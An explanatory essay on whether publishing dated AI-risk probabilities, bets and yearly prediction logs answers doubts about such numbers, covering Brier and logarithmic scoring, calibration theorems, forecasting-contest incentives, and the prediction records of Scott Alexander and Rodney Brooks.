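# Prediction logs, calibration scores and bets as a reply to doubts about AI risk probabilities

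## What the reply claims and what it answers

A warning about artificial intelligence (AI) is somewhat easier to check if it includes a probability. The sentence "advanced AI could pose serious risks to humanity" is compatible with both a safe century and a catastrophe, so whoever wrote it would have nothing to retract if people were still alive in 2101. A safe century would not refute the forecast "there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100", which left a 90% chance of that result, but it would count slightly against it. Anyone who collects the forecaster's other predictions can also check how often the events given a 10% chance happened.

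The AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders and writers who work on preventing catastrophes from advanced AI, often uses sentences of the second type. Its members have a slang term, p(doom), for a person's credence (the probability they assign, given what they know) that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Many academics in machine learning object that these numbers are guesses. A common answer from the safety side is that other people can at least check a guess stated as a probability, but can't check a hedge, meaning a statement that something "may" or "could" happen, with no number and often no date.

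### The objection

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) set out the objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past cases, as a car insurer does with the accident records of similar drivers, or by reasoning from a trusted model. Estimates of extinction by asteroid use both, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. For extinction by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find neither comparable past events nor a theory that could replace them. They call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers" because forecasters have only personal judgement to rely on.

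Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. Over several months, AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year) estimated the same risks and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor stress the wider gap between the experts' upper quartile, which was 12%, and the superforecasters' lower quartile, which was too close to zero to read off the chart. Those two figures differ at least a hundredfold. The medians differ about eightfold, which is still a large gap after months of argument.

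The objection is also political. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for example, burdens particular people and owes them a reason, which a bare number does not provide. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting as research or as an aid to private decisions. They also deny that a forecaster's good record on other questions could justify an extinction estimate, a claim that needs separate treatment.

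### The reply as premises

Set out in steps, the reply runs as follows.

1. When a probability comes with a date and resolution criteria, other people can score it, bet against it, and see when its author changes it.
2. They can do none of this with a hedge.
3. People who face this kind of accountability reason better, or at least their audience can learn which of them to trust.
4. Anyone who warns the public of a grave danger ought to speak in a form that makes such accountability possible.
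5. So stating numbers is more responsible than hedging.

Resolution here means deciding whether the forecast event happened, using criteria written beforehand. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

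The reply answers a somewhat different question from the one Narayanan and Kapoor ask. They want to know where the number comes from, while the reply concerns what other people can do with it afterwards. Even a complete guess can be fully accountable in that sense. To meet the objection, the reply's defenders have to claim that accountability eventually gives an audience some reason to believe certain forecasters about AI catastrophe, so their case depends mostly on the third premise. They can also make the smaller claim that a guess in numbers is better than the same guess in words.

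### Where the reply comes from

A quarrel during the 2012 American presidential election did much to shape the betting part of the reply. Nate Silver, who published statistical forecasts in the *New York Times*, was giving Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of winning when the television host Joe Scarborough, who thought the race was even, called Silver a "joke". Silver challenged Scarborough to a $1,000 bet, later raised to $2,000, with the money to go to the Red Cross. The newspaper's public editor mildly scolded Silver for it, according to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*.

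In *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012), the economist Alex Tabarrok argued instead that the newspaper should require its pundits to bet. Someone who does not believe their own forecast expects to lose more money betting on it than an honest forecaster does, so willingness to bet signals honest belief. To remove any temptation to manipulate the result, Tabarrok proposed that the *Times* stake part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied, choose the side at random, and not tell him which side he held until after the election.

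The scheme is cleverer than it looks, but its incentive is weaker than it looks. Suppose the contract pays one dollar if Obama wins and its price is Silver's stated probability. Because Silver's side of the bet is chosen at random, his expected gain is zero whatever probability he states. A bad forecast only makes the swings in his income larger, which gives him little reason to forecast well unless he dislikes risk.

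Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*, which reprinted Tabarrok's central passages, raised a difficulty with applying bets to other pundits. A pundit who writes that Obama "can win" if he makes the right case in the closing weeks has offered nothing to bet on. This is an electoral example of the reply's second premise.

Other economists doubted that bets show as much as Tabarrok hoped. The blogger Noah Smith, quoted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, pointed out that a bet may offset some other risk the bettor carries and so reveal little about belief. Tabarrok granted the point in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* but thought such cases rare, because most bets are too peculiar to offset cheaply elsewhere. He added that the prospect of having to bet makes people think more carefully before they speak. Tyler Cowen feared that an obligation to bet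 would become a tax on ideas. Bryan Caplan, a third economist, partly conceded this in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* but replied that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners correct them. Cowen's worry does apply to AI. A researcher with a half-formed concern about a new danger may not yet have a sensible number for it, and a norm of shaming people for unquantified remarks could delay the warning.

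A second strand comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped run the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting experiment funded by the research arm of the American intelligence agencies. Tetlock complains that experts protect themselves with what Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, call "vague verbiage". Their example is the Bay of Pigs. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that the invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he apparently took to mean better odds than that. The general who drafted the report later said he had expected readers to understand "not too good".

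Experiments support the anecdote. When researchers asked people what probability the word "possible" meant, the middle half of the answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points. The same reader also interprets a phrase differently depending on the subject. To most people, "a good chance" of being assaulted sounds higher than "a good chance" of rain.

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found that forecasters in the Good Judgment Project became more accurate when they were trained in probability, worked in teams, or, if they were among the best performers, joined elite teams. This is weaker support than it may appear for the third premise, that people reason better when somebody keeps score. The experiments compared trained with untrained people and teams with individuals, but the project scored everyone's forecasts,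 so there was no unscored group for comparison. There is firmer evidence that scores can rank forecasters by skill. Superforecasters, the top 2% in each year, stayed ahead over hundreds of later questions, whereas they would have fallen back towards the average if their success had been pure luck. Their move into elite teams probably accounts for some of that lead.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, applied these ideas to AI in a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Molly Hickman disclosed that she was then a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, and she had earlier worked for the Forecasting Research Institute. She first argues that no one abstains from forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a risk as "negligible", and they hold that restricting AI development would increase the risk of catastrophe. Both are vague claims about the future, so Hickman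 asks the sceptics for numbers too: how small the first risk is, and how large the increase would be.

She then argues that forecasting is worthwhile even without a reference class. Forecasters of nuclear war have only one wartime use of the weapons and a handful of close calls to work from, but she thinks they should still try because it forces them to say which events would raise or lower the risk. Two people who disagree can also use numbers to see how differently they would respond to the same news, such as a severe AI-enabled cyberattack. Finally, she argues that if somebody is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI advances, others should discount that person's assurance that it is all hype. They can notice the pattern only if the person made forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong.

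Hickman's best illustration comes from geopolitics rather than AI. On 11 December 2021, Metaculus opened a question on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Press coverage over the following weeks included "probably won't", a presidential "distinct possibility", and a flat "no". The combined Metaculus forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Readers could follow the rise in these forecasts but not in the headlines. This is only one question, though, and Hickman chose it after the outcome was known.

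She does not claim much for the extinction estimates themselves. She thinks the details of how p(doom) figures are distributed matter less than the precursors of catastrophe that forecasters identify.

### How much accuracy vague words lose

A large test in geopolitics supports Hickman's claim that probabilities improve on ordinary expressions of likelihood. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker, Tetlock and colleagues, 2018) uses 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 participants in the Good Judgment Project made between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Every participant had made at least 25 predictions in a tournament year.

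Friedman and colleagues computed Brier scores for the original forecasts. They then imitated vague language by dividing the scale from 0 to 100% into a few categories and moving each forecast to the midpoint of its category. With three categories, standing for "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, any forecast between 67% and 100% became 83.3%. Two categories stood for phrases like "we judge that", which convey only that the writer thinks something is more likely than not. Seven categories stood for official vocabularies that run from "remote" to "almost certain". They scored the forecasts again and recorded the percentage by which the Brier score had worsened. Because many forecasts concerned the same question, they treated the question as the unit of analysis, which cut their effective sample from almost 900,000 forecasts to 380 questions.

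| Forecasters | Mean Brier score before rounding | Worse by, seven equal categories | Worse by, three categories | Worse by, two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The figures for superforecasters are enormous because they are percentages of small numbers. A superforecaster who gives 2% to something that does not happen scores 0.0004 on that forecast. Rounding the forecast to 25%, the midpoint of the lower half, raises the score to 0.0625, which is more than 150 times as bad. The medians are smaller, at 141.7% for two categories and 10.2% for seven, but rounding still destroyed more information for better forecasters. Friedman and colleagues estimate that the average superforecaster could reliably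 use about eleven distinct levels of probability. Skill, practice, an hour of training and teamwork were all associated with finer distinctions, but education and numeracy were not once the analysis allowed for skill.

In the table, ordinary forecasters lost very little accuracy when they had seven categories with known boundaries. With the unequal categories that American intelligence adopted in 2015, the average loss was only 0.7%. So a careful writer who hedges with "unlikely" instead of giving a figure, and publishes the range the word covers, loses almost no accuracy unless that writer is exceptionally good. But "could" is much vaguer than anything Friedman and colleagues tested. By their method it would be a single category from 0 to 100%, with its midpoint at 50% and a Brier score of 0.25, worse than the 0.153 for the forecasts as made. Readers don't actually take "could" to mean 50%,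 but they can't tell what probability the writer has in mind.

It is doubtful how far the result extends to AI catastrophe. Participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether the result holds over horizons of several years. The participants were also volunteers, and the study simulated the verbal answers rather than assigning some people to answer in words and others in numbers.

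Low probabilities are a further problem because most of the tournament estimates of AI extinction are low. Rounding forecasts between 0 and 14% clearly worsened superforecasters' results but very slightly improved the median result for all forecasters. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so it penalizes confident errors most heavily. Under that score, the median improved by 7.5%. Much of the precision in ordinary forecasters' small probabilities seems to have been overconfidence.

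The method for finding out how much precision is informative is also disputed. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, a forum post with its own analysis of forecasting data, rejects rounding probabilities in favor of adding random noise to the logarithm of the odds. The noise method is attractive for rare events, because rounding to equal categories treats a move from 1% to 5% like a move from 48% to 52%, although the first multiplies the odds by about five and the second barely changes them.

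### Dates without probabilities, probabilities without dates

A date often does more than a number to expose a forecaster to correction, though the first two premises give the impression that the number does this. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every New Year until 2050 to hold himself accountable. He gives no probabilities, only a year and a label: NET for "no earlier than", BY for "by", and NIML for "not in my lifetime", which he counts as not before 2050. He leaves the original wording alone and marks each entry as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic when its time comes. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that the list had held up pretty well and that he had been, if anything, a little too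 optimistic about the pace of technology.

A dated prediction with no probability attached is easier to prove wrong than a probability. Brooks wrote that driverless taxi services would reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028. If they had done so in 2025, he would have been wrong, whereas a forecaster who had given the event a 5% chance could have blamed bad luck. But Brooks's readers cannot tell which predictions he was nearly sure of, so they cannot check his calibration, and a safe "no earlier than" prediction counts as much as a daring one.

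Brooks's most recent update also shows how much depends on the judge. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, he ruled on seven predictions before their dates had arrived and left 19 open. He has a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like something he said would take longer but that, in his view, are not what companies had promised. His example is Waymo's taxis, which have remote human staff to help them out of difficulties. That category favours him, but on the 50-city prediction he agreed to count services with remote operators, which made it easier for events to prove him wrong. Both rulings may well be fair. But Brooks is judging his own forecasts, and the meaning of "driverless" has changed since 2018. This is why it helps to write resolution criteria beforehand and, better still, to let somebody else apply them.

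A number given without a date or criteria is the opposite case. "My p(doom) is 10%" sounds more exact than "AI could be catastrophic", but it leaves open whether the speaker means this decade or the next thousand years, and whether "doom" covers only extinction or also a permanent loss of human control. The speaker therefore never has to admit error. Without a dated log, the speaker can also say 10% in one interview and 30% in the next, and later remember whichever looks better. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that in parts of the safety community a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause, and an undated number suits that purpose well. Defenders of the reply should accept that such a number makes the speaker no more accountable than a hedge does, since their first premise requires a date and criteria.

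### Why one forecast is not enough

Even with a date, criteria and a log, a single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance. When Russia invaded, that forecast earned a Brier score of about 0.44, worse than the 0.25 they would have had for saying 50%. But the invasion alone doesn't show whether they misread the evidence or read it correctly and the less likely outcome happened.

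Only a series of forecasts can separate judgement from luck. Caplan makes the point about wagers on Econlib: anyone can win a single bet by luck, but he had won 14 out of 14. If each had been an even bet between equally informed people, the chance of such a run would be one in 16,384. (Caplan chose which bets to take, and the odds were not necessarily even, so the true figure is less flattering.)

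Testing forecasts of small probabilities takes a longer series of questions. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and it does not happen. The first gave that outcome 90% and the second 99%, so an observer who began with equal trust in both should now favour the second by 1.1 to 1. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the observer would need about 32 separate questions on which the two disagreed in the same way, all resolved "no".

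## How probability forecasts are scored

Scoring a forecast requires a question with a definite answer. "Will governments get AI under control?" has no definite answer. "Will the United States Congress pass a law before 1 January 2028 that requires developers of large AI models to hold a licence?" comes closer, but the question's writer still has to define "large", say whether a bill counts if the president vetoes it, and name the person or source that will decide the answer. Forecasters then give their probabilities. Once the answer is decided, a scoring rule turns each probability and its outcome into a number, and a forecaster's score is the average of those numbers over many questions.

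Small faults in a question's wording can change a contest's rankings. The blogger Scott Alexander ran a forecasting contest on the events of 2022. One of its 71 yes-or-no questions asked whether a Cabinet-level official in the Biden administration would resign. The organisers first ruled that none had. After a participant complained about flaws in the rulings, they accepted that Eric Lander, a science adviser who had resigned, technically held Cabinet rank. This and other corrections changed who came third, fourth and fifth, and the organisers gave prizes under both versions of the results.

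### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let f be the stated probability of an event, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Logarithmic score = (1/N) × Σ [o × ln f + (1 − o) × ln(1 − f)]

The second formula looks worse than it is. One half of each term is always zero, which leaves the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who was certain and right gets zero and everyone else gets a negative number, so higher is better here. (Some contests reverse the sign.)

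| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | −0.01 |
| 80% | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 20% | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 1% | 0.980 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |

The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the logarithmic score has no lower limit. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, and their average stays there however well they forecast afterwards. The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%, which is a serious weakness for forecasts of extinction.

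The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to analyse the weather. He wanted a formula that would give them no reason to "play the system". His version adds the squared errors for both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern score for a yes-or-no question. Scores from different sources are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

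### Why the Brier score is proper

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster's expected score is best when they report their true credence. Suppose a forecaster's credence in an event is p, and they are wondering whether to report some other number, f. They expect to score (1 − f)² with probability p and f² with probability 1 − p:

Expected Brier score = p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

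The forecaster has no control over the last term, p(1 − p). The term (f − p)² is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise, so any dishonest forecast makes the expected score worse. The logarithmic score is also proper. Its expected value is p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f), and setting the derivative to zero again gives f = p.

Many sensible-looking rules fail this test. One example is scoring forecasts by their distance from the outcome, without squaring it. Someone with a credence of 70% expects an error of 0.42 if they report 70%, but only 0.30 if they report 100%. Under this rule, forecasters minimize their expected error by reporting 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to their credence.

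However, a proper scoring rule only gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Someone who sincerely believes nonsense still expects to score best by reporting it. This incentive also depends on the forecaster caring only about the expected score.

### Two calibrated forecasters

Two forecasters give probabilities for the same ten events, seven of which happen. Forecaster A gives 80% to five events, four of which happen, and 60% to the other five, three of which happen. Forecaster B gives 70% to all ten. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated.

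At 80%, A's squared error is 0.04 for each of the four successes and 0.64 for the one failure. At 60%, it is 0.16 for each of the three successes and 0.36 for each of the two failures. These add up to 2.00 over ten forecasts, so A's Brier score is 0.20. B has seven squared errors of 0.09 and three of 0.49, for a total of 2.10 and a score of 0.21. A also has the better logarithmic score, at −0.587 to B's −0.611.

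A did better by sorting the events into a likelier and a less likely group. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way of splitting the Brier score that isolates this ability:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

Calculating the parts starts with grouping forecasts that have the same stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the fraction of its events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's fraction and the overall fraction of events that happened, averaged in the same way. Base-rate uncertainty is the overall fraction multiplied by one minus that fraction.

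| | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Murphy's "resolution" measures how well a forecaster separates events that are likely to happen from events that are not. It is unrelated to the resolution of a question. B has no resolution in Murphy's sense because B put every event in the same group.

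Base-rate uncertainty depends on the questions, not the forecaster. It equals the score of someone who knew the overall frequency and always forecast it. In Brier's example it rained on three of ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21 in modern units. The actual forecasts scored about 0.095. Comparing raw scores across different sets of questions is misleading because their base-rate uncertainty can differ. A score of 0.10 is excellent when about half the answers are yes, but poor when nearly all of them are no.

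A third forecaster, C, sorts the events exactly as A does but exaggerates the difference between the groups, saying 90% where A says 80% and 50% where A says 60%. C's resolution and calibration error are both 0.01, which gives a Brier score of 0.21, the same as B's. But C's forecasts are more useful than B's, because anyone who notices the pattern can read C's 90% as 80% and C's 50% as 60%, and so recover all of A's accuracy. No such adjustment would improve B's forecasts. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistician can in principle always correct poor calibration afterwards, but that no such correction will improve resolution.

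Foster and Hart (2022) prove in *Calibeating* that the correction works without hindsight. Each time a forecaster says 90%, the correction replaces that number with the frequency of the event on the earlier occasions when the forecaster said 90%. In the long run this lowers the Brier score by the full calibration error, whatever pattern the events follow. They also give a starker example of the contrast between B and C, in which it rains every second day. One forecaster says 50% every day, is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days, and would fail a calibration test but scores 0.0625.

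### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

B at least had to know that about 70% of the events would happen. A forecaster who doesn't know even that can still be well calibrated by giving 50% to each event and 50% to its opposite, because exactly half of those forecasts will come true. This trick is easy to spot in a list of forecasts, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved a much more general result in *Asymptotic Calibration*. Given enough time, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can keep the stated probabilities as close as they like to the observed frequencies, whatever the weather does.

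Forecasting can be treated as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather to make the forecasts wrong. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can make it rain whenever the rule gives a chance below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. The forecaster can prevent this by choosing each day's number partly at random. The opponent may know how likely each forecast is, but has to choose the weather without knowing which one the forecaster will announce.

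Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that he first suggested in 1995. The forecaster may announce only multiples of 10%. The proof starts with an easier game in which Nature reveals its strategy beforehand, including the probabilities of any random choices. The forecaster can then calculate the true chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest 10%. On days with a forecast of 70%, the true chance lies between 65% and 75%. After enough such days, the observed frequency will probably be within five points of that range, so the calibration error is at most ten points.

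In the real game, the forecaster doesn't know Nature's strategy in advance. But John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers any finite game between two opponents who may randomize. It guarantees that if a player can secure a result against every strategy when told it in advance, a single randomized strategy secures the same result without that knowledge. So one method of forecasting is calibrated for all possible weather. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected error down to 1/N, which means 1,000 days for an error of ten percentage points and 8,000 days for five. According to Hart, journals repeatedly rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the technical report.

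Human forecasters don't choose their numbers this way, so the theorem is no reason to suspect them of cheating, but it does mean that good calibration alone is not evidence of knowledge. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be judged by the Brier score instead, which no one can reduce to zero by technique alone. If rain is as random as a coin toss, every forecaster will score at least about 0.25 in the long run. When there is a real pattern, only a forecaster who has spotted it can score lower.

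Even the Brier score is limited as a test of one forecaster. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) reviews a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni about tests that reach a verdict after finitely many forecasts and nearly always pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The theorem shows that an ignorant forecaster who knows how such a test works can pass it too. A pass mark for a proper score does not solve the problem, because the examiner would have to know beforehand how predictable the events were. Proper scores are good for comparing forecasters on the same questions. If one of two forecasters knows the probabilities, a fairly simple comparison will identify that person, but if neither does, the winner may only be the less ignorant of the two.

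These theorems assume the ignorant forecaster has unlimited computing power. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, which mathematicians think is probably impossible. The practical danger is therefore smaller than Sandroni's theorem suggests, and most people who want a flattering record will use easier methods.

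### Choosing the questions

The easiest way to get a good score is to pick questions with obvious answers. A person who gives 99% to a hundred near-certainties will have excellent calibration and a Brier score close to zero. A less obvious way is to mix equal numbers of sure things and coin tosses and give them all 75%. About three quarters of them will happen, so the forecaster appears to be good at recognizing 75% chances.

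Even honest forecasters have an incentive to skip uncertain questions if they want a low average Brier score, as Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. On a question whose true probability is q, even a forecaster who knows q expects to score q(1 − q). Someone with an average of 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, should therefore skip every question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%, although these are the questions on which the public most needs help. If they answer one with a forecast between 40% and 60%, their average gets worse however the question turns out.

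Some contests measure each forecaster against the other participants instead. This removes most of the reward for answering easy questions, but if the contest averages the results, forecasters still benefit from skipping questions on which the crowd is already nearly right. If the contest adds up the results, they can benefit from answering questions they know nothing about. Suppose two people give an event 60% and 80%, and a third knows nothing and copies their average of 70%. If the event happens, the third scores 0.09 against the others' mean of 0.10. If it does not, the scores are 0.49 and 0.50. The copier's score is better by 0.01 either way. One of the paper's two authors, who was among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought that a newcomer could reach the top 100 there within a few months just by copying the median.

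Sempere and Lawsen suggest requiring everyone to answer every question, or using the community's median forecast for any question a person skips. A commentator who writes their own questions can use neither remedy, so readers of that commentator's log should consider what another competent forecaster would have scored on the same questions.

### Ten forecasts at 80%

The effect of luck on a forecaster's score is harder to remove. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 80% to each of ten unrelated events, the most likely result is that eight happen, but the chance of exactly eight is only 30%. The table compares this forecaster with an overconfident one who also says 80%, but for events that each have a 60% chance.

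| Events that happen, out of ten | If the true chance is 80% | If the true chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 0.6% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 4.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 12.1% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 21.5% |
| 6 | 8.8% | 25.1% |
| 5 or fewer | 3.3% | 36.7% |

The good forecaster looks overconfident about one time in eight, because six or fewer of the events happen. The overconfident forecaster looks well calibrated about one time in six, because eight or more happen. A result of seven is almost equally likely for both.

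The observed frequency becomes more precise with more forecasts, but slowly. Its standard deviation is about 13 percentage points with ten forecasts, 4 points with a hundred and 2.5 points with 256. A typical yearly log has a few dozen forecasts spread over several levels of probability, which is enough to detect gross overconfidence but little else.

Brier scores are just as noisy. If A's probabilities of 80% and 60% are exactly right and B keeps forecasting 70%, B will still get the better score over ten new questions about 36% of the time. A's expected advantage is 0.01 per question, and it takes roughly 320 questions for that advantage to reach twice its standard error.

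These calculations assume the events are independent, and events in the same field rarely are. Ten forecasts about what AI models will achieve next year may all depend on how fast the field advances. If it advances faster than expected, a forecaster who was slightly too optimistic can look very accurate on all ten.

### What prizes do to honest forecasts

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, but misreporting them can improve the chance of winning a contest. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one player knew the true probabilities and competed with 30 others of varying skill. This player finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting one forecast, and 17.3% when distorting two. The distortions made the player's score worse on average but more variable,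 which raised the chance of the unusually good score needed to win a prize.

Another simulation used ten yes-or-no questions and 35 players. Skilled players who changed their forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random were the most likely to reach the top five. Skilled players who reported honestly were the least likely to, behind even unskilled players, some of whom got lucky.

Contestants do behave like this. Entrants to Alexander's 2022 contest were told on the entry form that they had nothing to gain by giving anything but their honest predictions. Zach Stein-Perlman, a research analyst at AI Impacts, a nonprofit that tries to predict the course of AI, wrote his objection in the pseudonym he entered under. "I don't care about expected score, just probability of doing very well," he wrote, and he offered to let the organisers exclude him from their analysis. He came eighth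 out of 508. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, said afterwards that he too had tried to maximize his chance of winning, because last place was no worse than second. He thought other entrants were underrating the risk that Russia would invade Ukraine, so he also raised his probabilities on questions about inflation and asset prices that an invasion would affect. He believed that if Russia had not invaded, he would have done much worse than the average entrant.

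Adding many more questions to a contest weakens this incentive, because a few lucky gambles count for less. In Sempere and Lawsen's simulations with Metaculus's scoring rule, the gain from distorting a single forecast mostly disappeared after about ten questions. They also propose awarding prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores, so that every improvement in the expected score raises the chance of a prize. The number of tickets is hard to set, because forecasters have little reason to work hard if good ones get only a few more tickets than mediocre ones, and are tempted to gamble again if good ones get far more.

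Platforms can also spoil a proper rule by the way they average it over time. In 2021 Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days a question was actually open. Sempere and Lawsen consider a question that stays open for a year unless the event happens. The event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from the start, and otherwise it will not happen at all. If it happens, the question closes, and the forecast from those two weeks makes up the whole score. If it doesn't, the same forecast counts for only 2 weeks in 52. A forecaster who reports f for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards expects to score

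0.1 × (1 − f)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × f²

which is lowest when f is about 74%. So a forecaster who believes 10% should report 74%. The platform could fix this by dividing by the planned length of the question instead of the actual one.

The flaw matters for AI because many questions about whether a system will reach some milestone by a given year can close early only if the answer is yes. It also bears on the evidence about superforecasters. The company behind the site told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the problem during the government tournament that made the company well known, and that the other participants had voted not to correct it. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on the tournament's findings was small, since the Good Judgment Project won by a much wider margin than the flaw could explain. The platform superforecasters now use has a proper scoring rule.

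Changing the scoring formula won't make forecasters patient about distant results. One of the best forecasters on another platform, CSET-Foretell, commented on a question about whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against a big technology company within four years. He wrote that a yes would earn him many points soon, but a no would probably come only after he had stopped caring about his score. Forecasts about AI in 2040 or 2100 take much longer to resolve.

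Competition also discourages forecasters from explaining their forecasts. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, participation in the first round was so low that the organisers began to require at least three published comments from each participant. A top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they now commented less, especially when money was at stake, because sharing insights helped their rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a probability alone gives the public no reason to accept it, and prizes for accuracy can lead forecasters to publish fewer of their reasons.

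Outside tournaments, the reward for forecasting is usually reputation. Sempere and Lawsen note that forecasters can enter competitions on many platforms and publicize only their good results.

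## Yearly prediction logs and calibration exercises

A forecaster who publishes a list of probabilities in January and grades every item a year later can't advertise only the successes. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, did this for every year from 2014 to 2021. Many people in the AI safety community read him, and his lists are the usual example of a good public forecasting record. Such scrupulousness "does approach the divine", according to Econlib (2017).

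### How Alexander keeps score

Each list gives probabilities for about a hundred statements. Unless he says otherwise, the deadline is the end of the year. For 2021 he gave 5% to the recall of California's governor, 70% to the Tokyo Olympics taking place on schedule, and 60% to his own engagement. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2021) he explained that he tries to avoid research and market prices when he writes the list, because he wants to test how well he judges his own certainty. He redacts some predictions about his private life and his friends, so readers have to take his word for how those turned out.

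At the end of the year he marks which predictions came true and throws out those that proved confusing or depended on a condition that never arose. He then turns every probability below 50% into a prediction of the opposite, so that a 10% chance of rain becomes a 90% chance of no rain, and counts how many predictions came true at each probability level. The table combines his counts from Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions* and *Grading My 2021 Predictions* (2022).

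| Stated probability | Came true, 2020 | Came true, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 of 9 (22%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| 60% | 8 of 16 (50%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| 70% | 15 of 21 (71%) | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| 80% | 14 of 22 (64%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| 90% | 16 of 19 (84%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| 95% or more | very few predictions | 8 of 8 (100%) |

Alexander judged his 2021 predictions "very slightly underconfident" except at the 60% confidence level. He saw no consistent pattern of errors and did not plan to change much. In 2020, for the first time, he had been overconfident at every level except 70%.

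The 50% row means very little, and Alexander's readers argue about it every year. He gave Donald Trump's re-election in 2020 a 50% chance, which counted as a miss. If he had written "Trump is not re-elected: 50%", the same belief would have counted as a hit.

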